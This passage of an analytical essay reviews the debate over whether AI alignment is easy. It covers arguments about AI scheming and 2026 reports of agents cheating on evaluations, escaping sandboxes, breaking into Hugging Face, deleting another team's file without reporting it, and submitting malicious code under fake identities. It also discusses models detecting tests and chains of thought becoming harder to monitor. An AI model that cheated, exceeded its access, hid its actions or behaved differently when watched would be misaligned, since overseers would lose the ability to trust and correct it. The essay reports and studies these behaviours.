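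One experiment supports both sides. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. This shows that a model can learn the wrong goal from accurate rewards. But placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to correct the agent, even though many strange goals would still have fitted the new data. The researchers could fix the problem because they knew what the agent had confused with the coin. To distinguish a schemer from an honest model in the same way, developers would have to give the model a real chance to seize power during training.

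The AI researcher Alex Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, agreed that counting functions gives almost no evidence about what training will produce. He thought a sound argument would have to count settings of the weights, because some functions correspond to many more settings than others. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, said he had always meant this. Turner did not see how he could have, since Hubinger agreed that nobody understood the space of weights well enough to do the count.

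Turner limited his conclusion to models trained on text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback, and he excluded systems deliberately trained to act autonomously. He did not claim that alignment was easy, and he worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. The leading models of 2026 are agents trained with extensive reinforcement learning, so his conclusion does not cover them.

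The strict counting argument fails because gradient descent does not select at random. The hazy version is still a weak reason not to dismiss scheming. But refuting an argument for scheming does not show that its probability is one in a thousand. That would take good evidence about which goals training favours, and the essay only sketches some. The essay's claim is also limited to "spontaneous" scheming, which leaves out AIs that learn to deceive people because their training rewarded deception. One commenter thought this was the more plausible way for scheming to arise.

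### Cheating by AI agents in 2026

Belrose's claim about reward hacking is easier to test, since AI agents now have many chances to cheat. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

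Preference training of the kind Belrose recommended had been standard for years by then, and it did not stop these models from cheating. Belrose could reply that the models learned to cheat from later reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks. That may be true, but it would mean that adding a different kind of training can override friendly habits, as Byrnes had warned.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

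| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates support Pope and Belrose's view that developers can train very capable models to behave well. But the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, which counts against Belrose's stronger claim that many imperfect methods will all produce friendly habits. Both observations fit AISI's explanation, which attributes cheating largely to the specific training techniques and "not just raw capability", in a statement included in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

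Cheating on a task is not scheming, because the agent may have no aim beyond finishing. But InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways. The generalisation that Belrose was relying on to spread good habits can evidently spread bad ones too.

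### Improvement between models

Some developers have reduced bad behaviour from one model to the next. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 less prone than its predecessor, in controlled tests, to escape from sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs). After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rate of 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Both companies could measure a bad behaviour in one model and check for it in the next, much as "AI is easy to control" had said developers could.

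The behaviour they were trying to reduce was serious. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 test by AISI, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic called this behaviour severe, and Arghire says the model ignored the real-world harm. If the model understood that harm, the incident is an example of the gap Soares pointed to in 2023 between knowing what people want and caring about it. It would then weaken Pope's argument that because human values are easy to learn, they will also be easy to connect to an AI's decisions.

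GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0% on OpenAI's test of staying within the target, is harder to supervise in another way. Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that Astra relies on this written reasoning less than earlier models did. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" that chains of thought were becoming harder to monitor, because the company's safety strategy depends on monitoring them and has no good substitute.

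The trend weakens Belrose's suggestion that developers could force an AI to explain its thinking in human language. This matters because developers would find a hidden plan most easily if the model had to write it down. The trend does not refute the 0.1% estimate, because it does not show that Astra has such a plan.

### Models that suspect a test

Low rates of misbehaviour are less reassuring if models recognise tests. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to mention that it was being tested, and it may have suspected a test even more often, since it writes out less of its reasoning. The independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its tests of Astra less informative.

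Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 95% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 60% of the rest. Its testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of only 3%, since 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. None of these results shows that Astra behaves like this, since a model can suspect a test and still do what it would have done anyway. But a low rate in tests cannot rule it out, so that rate is better evidence of how a model behaves in tests than in ordinary use.

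This also weakens the essay's claims about experiments. Developers can still repeat a test as often as they like, but repetition does not help if the model treats every run as a test.

All of these results come from tasks where people can work out afterwards what an agent did and whether it was allowed. With an AI far beyond human ability, a cheating rate near zero might mean that the system was honest, or that its graders could no longer recognise cheating. The second possibility was Marks's concern about rewarding work that only looks good. The bad results, such as an agent deleting another team's file as a shortcut to finishing a job, also do not show that a much more capable successor would have a long-term goal of its own or would try to take power from people to achieve it.

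## The attempt to build a community, and the charge of groupthink

Pope and Belrose wanted to build a community around their view as well as argue for it. In early December 2023, a LessWrong reader asked for a dialogue between someone with Soares's beliefs and someone with Belrose's. In a comment under Soares's *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Belrose offered to take part and added that Pope and "the others in the Optimist community" were writing posts that would criticise the arguments for pessimism more directly. Belrose did not name the others or say how many there were.

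### What the project stood for

Belrose explained "AI optimism" as the belief that alignment is easy, plus a few ethical and political values. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought these values included support for open-source AI, which would fit Belrose and Pope's opposition to a pause and Pope's dislike of concentrating the technology in a few hands. Pope told Oregon State University that he worried less about a malicious "ghost in the machine" than about ordinary questions, such as who would have access to AI and who would benefit.

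Readers compared the project with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. In *Links For January 2024* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander listed optimists.ai just after a poll in which accelerationism had a net favourability of −51%, lower than Satanism. His entry, which the archive page *Nora Belrose* reproduces, compared the site to e/acc but said its authors had "thought about it a lot" and sometimes argued well. He was unsure how far he agreed with Pope and Belrose, but he recommended reading them and said they were the people he would contact first for a debate.

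The two movements also differed over alignment. A commenter under Soares's post called accelerationists nihilists who did not care whether anyone aligned AI, and guessed that Belrose had chosen the label partly in reaction to them. That was a hostile description of e/acc, but Pope and Belrose did care about alignment. Their whole case was that alignment works, so good evidence that it was failing would have counted against them, but not against someone who wants faster progress whatever happens to humanity.

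The project promised more than it is known to have published. In a comment under the post by Byrnes, Marks mentioned that the website promised a document answering the pessimists, and he listed the points he hoped it would cover. Belrose also promised to explain why so many people were too pessimistic. The February 2024 essay on counting arguments partly fulfilled the first promise, but it did not include what Marks had mainly asked for, a concrete account of how each generation of AI would keep the next one aligned.

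The February 2024 essay is still the first post listed on a May 2026 copy of Pope's Alignment Forum profile, and Belrose's dated statements about the project stop around February 2024. At least one 2026 LessWrong reading list still recommended the site to people who doubt that doom is inevitable, and it singled out "AI is easy to control" and the essay on counting arguments.

### The quarrel over the name

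In a long reply to Belrose's phrase "Optimist community", a commenter asked Belrose not to "recklessly invent new tribes". The commenter thought most people who had considered the dangers of AI, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, did not see themselves as members of an optimist or a pessimist community. The commenter argued that such labels tend to be self-fulfilling and could divide friends who had never thought of themselves as on different sides.

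Someone else accused the commenter of "playing dumb", and wrote that the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism were already pessimistic and the optimists' brand was a reaction to that. But this person had criticised the brand too, arguing that a belief about AI should follow the evidence and not become an identity.

Part of the trouble was that "optimist" can describe a person's temperament or their estimate of the risk, and a cheerful person may still think doom is likely. A third commenter argued that mixing the two causes tension, because an optimistic temperament seems morally better, so people may feel they ought to believe that doom is unlikely. A novelist who wrote about the project that December made a related objection. He defined optimism as giving good outcomes too much weight. This had served him well as a writer, because a rejected book wastes only time, but he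 thought it a terrible policy for eating unknown mushrooms or building superintelligence.

Belrose answered that neither author used the word that way. They meant only that they believed things would probably turn out well, and a belief can be optimistic without being biased. Another reader pointed out that people on LessWrong constantly called themselves pessimistic about AI without anyone asking them to justify the word.

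Belrose was right about the word "optimism", but the objection to forming a community around it is stronger. An optimist whose estimate of the probability of doom rises from 1% to 20% has to leave the group as well as revise the estimate. People whose friends and employer all expect doom face the same problem if their estimate falls.

### Was there a consensus?

AI researchers in general had no pessimistic consensus for Pope and Belrose to oppose. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability of the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.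 The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, and the gap suggests that the answers depend a good deal on wording. Still, both medians are far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and 5% was Pope's own figure in March 2023.

Opinion around LessWrong was also more varied than the label "pessimist" suggests. To show this, the commenter who objected to tribes collected statements from well-known members. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah had said in 2019 that there was a 90% chance AI would be safe even without extra work by people worried about it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10–20% in December 2022, and Alexander put it at about 33% three months later. The commenter chose these examples to make a point, so they show the range of opinion and not the average. If one counts everything outside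 Shah's 90% as risk, all three estimates are much higher than 1%, so someone who estimated 1% really was unusual there.

The Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* measures influence by money instead. It calls pessimism the "intellectual incumbent" and credits it with $883 million of economic activity over ten years, a figure it later raised to about $1.5 billion. That much money can shape what researchers study and who gets hired. But the money came largely from effective altruist donors such as Open Philanthropy, which had also awarded Pope a prize for arguing against one of the pessimists' main arguments.

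Belrose instead attributed the pessimism among safety researchers to self-selection. If 1,000 young researchers were evenly split on whether AI is very dangerous, and 20% of the worried half but only 2% of the others went into AI safety, the field would gain 100 worried people and 10 unworried ones. About 91% of the new entrants would be worried, even though nobody had pressured them. Belrose therefore saw no reason to defer to the typical safety researcher. Self-selection is a fair reason to discount the number of worried researchers, but not their arguments, and it applies equally to a community of self-described optimists.

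### The quarrel over engagement

Soares said he had only skimmed "AI is easy to control" before replying to it. He posted his notes because he had nothing more polished to offer. One reader estimated the essay's length at about 3,000 words, or perhaps 15 minutes of reading.

Pope was annoyed. Although he opened his comment by saying that he had "only briefly skimmed this response", he asked Soares either to read the essay properly or not to reply. He suspected that Soares was matching its phrases to arguments Soares had already dismissed and repeating his stock answers. On the white-box argument, at least, Soares had answered a claim that the essay did not make.

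Some readers thought a quick reaction from Soares was better than none, since his views were influential and he had at least explained why he was not going further. Another reader said such replies made the case for doom look weaker. A third had seen the same thing from the other side, on a forum for people who run language models on their own computers. Users there kept repeating false claims about what AI safety researchers believe, and nobody corrected them because nobody there thought those researchers worth understanding.

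In his newsletter that week, Mowshowitz complained that Pope and Belrose presented their claims as obvious and constantly told critics that they had misunderstood. A reader replied that many people had the same experience arguing with Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz answered that he had spent hours working out what Pope meant in the evolution essay, written a rebuttal longer than the original, and spent hours more on Pope's reply, conceding some mistakes and asking detailed questions. Pope did not continue the exchange, and Mowshowitz said he did not know what else a person trying to understand was supposed to do.

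The reader still saw a double standard. Pope had written a long, careful reply to Yudkowsky in March 2023 and received only a few brief comments back, so Mowshowitz had gotten more from Pope than Pope had from Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's post had been a mistake, but he denied that people on LessWrong generally behaved as Pope and Belrose did. Another commenter said that pessimists had spent years arguing with Christiano and others who were less worried, and that their duty to answer critics did not necessarily require them to answer Pope and Belrose.

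The reader had a good case against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they were asking the world to stop building advanced AI and two researchers had answered them in detail. But Vaniver, Byrnes, Marks and Mowshowitz all wrote replies that addressed Pope and Belrose's arguments, so the case does not extend to LessWrong as a whole.

Mowshowitz kept trying for another month. In *AI #48*, on 18 January 2024, he called Pope and Belrose "pretty much the closest thing we have to Worthy Opponents", because they made real claims and built real models, and he thought they might have insights he was missing. At the end of a long analysis of Belrose's views, he wondered whether either side was getting better at understanding the other. He planned to engage less unless that changed, though he thought a long in-person meeting might still work.

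### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of foreign-policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. In his account, groupthink occurs when the desire to agree in a close-knit group overrides the members' motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically. His list of symptoms includes pressure on dissenters, members keeping their doubts to themselves, an illusion that everyone agrees, and stereotyped views of opponents. A group can be mistaken or nearly unanimous without groupthink.

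The pessimists did not hide dissent. Pope and Belrose published on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where pessimists were most likely to read them. Byrnes, who was much more pessimistic, said he was happy to see them arguing about substance when so much of the debate had sunk into personal attacks.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum let readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. Belrose's reply to Byrnes scored +18 for quality and −57 for agreement. Votes from established users carry more weight, so the scores are not head counts, but they do show that voters strongly disagreed with the reply while considering it worth reading. In a group suffering from groupthink, one would expect both scores to be negative. A score of −57 might still discourage a newcomer who privately agreed with Belrose, and the votes don't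 show how many people stayed silent for that reason.

One person's account gives some evidence elsewhere of the kind of social pressure Janis described. An effective altruist who opposed slowing AI down complained that support for a slowdown had become a "sacred" value that united the community more strongly than its older principles did. He felt the need to state publicly that he still counted as an effective altruist.

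Shared vocabulary made it harder for the two sides to read each other accurately. When the argument about "white boxes" became repetitive, a commenter under Soares's post advised everyone to "taboo" the term, which on LessWrong means to avoid a word for the rest of a discussion, as in the board game. Another commenter objected that people who did not know the reference would misunderstand "taboo" as well. Pope's writing was also hard to follow. One reader tried to follow his arguments to judge whether the pessimists were treating him fairly, but gave up and judged the simpler exchanges instead. This reader thought that Pope sometimes misread Yudkowsky's easy points, and that Yudkowsky did not make enough allowance for Pope's loose wording.

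The hardest thing to establish is whether the arguments could change anyone's mind. The commenter who objected to the optimists' name said that some of Pope's and Belrose's arguments had led people he knew to rethink their positions and move somewhat in that direction. Mowshowitz conceded particular misreadings but kept his conclusion, and he could not recall Pope accepting any of his points. Few people on either side announced a large change of view. This alone does not show groupthink, because people who understand an objection and find it weak also keep their opinions. Unlike victims of groupthink, though, they can state the objection correctly, and by that test Byrnes and Marks do much better than Soares did in his quick reply.

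The charge of groupthink therefore fits the behaviour of a few prominent people better than that of the wider community. Self-selection could explain much of the remaining agreement.

### Dissent after AI Optimism

By late 2025 other people were making the case against doom. The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work with AI, replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They objected mainly to the book's method. They argued that a theory of how training shapes AI motives should make predictions about existing systems, and that the book's theory made none that could be proved wrong.

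The book's online appendix does offer evidence that AIs have "alien drives", including a model that cheated on coding tasks and Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-founders answered that cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human failings, so the examples support a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. This is a reasonable point about where the behaviour comes from, but it is less reassuring about safety, since many humans have seized power when they could.

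They also attacked the claim that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's real goals. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. The comparison works only if we know as much about AIs as we do about colleagues. People know from long experience why colleagues usually bake for the office, but the dispute with Yudkowsky is about what usually goes on inside a trained network.

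Before the book appeared, Barnett had complained on LessWrong that the theory could not be falsified. In the discussion of that complaint, one side held that if two theories predict the same things about today's AI, neither is more falsifiable than the other, so a forecast that all will go well is no more falsifiable than Yudkowsky's. The other side replied that some theories are less falsifiable than others. A theory that the sky is green, or that it is not green, can be wrong, but one that allows any colour cannot. The Mechanize founders think Yudkowsky's theory rules nothing out before AI becomes dangerous, because he and Soares failed to foresee language models as friendly as today's and afterwards said their theory had always allowed for them.

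Barnett and colleagues disputed the book's claim that humanity gets only one try, arguing that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for governments to shut down easily but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expected AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where developers could find and fix problems. The argument depends on how long that range lasts and on whether the problems found there resemble the ones that matter later.

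Their argument about evolution is close to Pope's, since both depend on the difference between adjusting a genome and adjusting a network's weights. They thought raising a child was a better comparison for training an AI. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

The essay does not mention Pope or Belrose, so their influence on it can only be inferred from resemblance. The closest link is in the comments on Soares's 2023 post, where a commenter compared a helpful AI to a kind stranger, much as the Mechanize founders later used the example of the colleague with cookies. The commenter also cited Pope's evolution essay as a source of similar reasoning. Both lines of argument therefore appeared in the same discussion two years earlier, but this does not show that one led to the other.

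A reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 January 2026. It scored +108, so harsh criticism of Yudkowsky could still find an appreciative audience there. One critic replied that Yudkowsky had answered the demand for a single kind of evidence many years earlier.

The founders' careers angered people more than their arguments did. Before starting a company to speed up automation, Erdil and Besiroglu had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and received money from Open Philanthropy. Chris Leong, in *Chris_Leong's Shortform*, called this "a massive burning of the commons". He thought forecasting and evaluation groups needed staff with varied views to counter bias, but that this worked only if staff who were less worried about AI did not use what they learned there to profit from the AI boom. If such groups respond by hiring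 only people who are already worried, they will hear fewer objections from their own staff, even if every forum stays open to critics.
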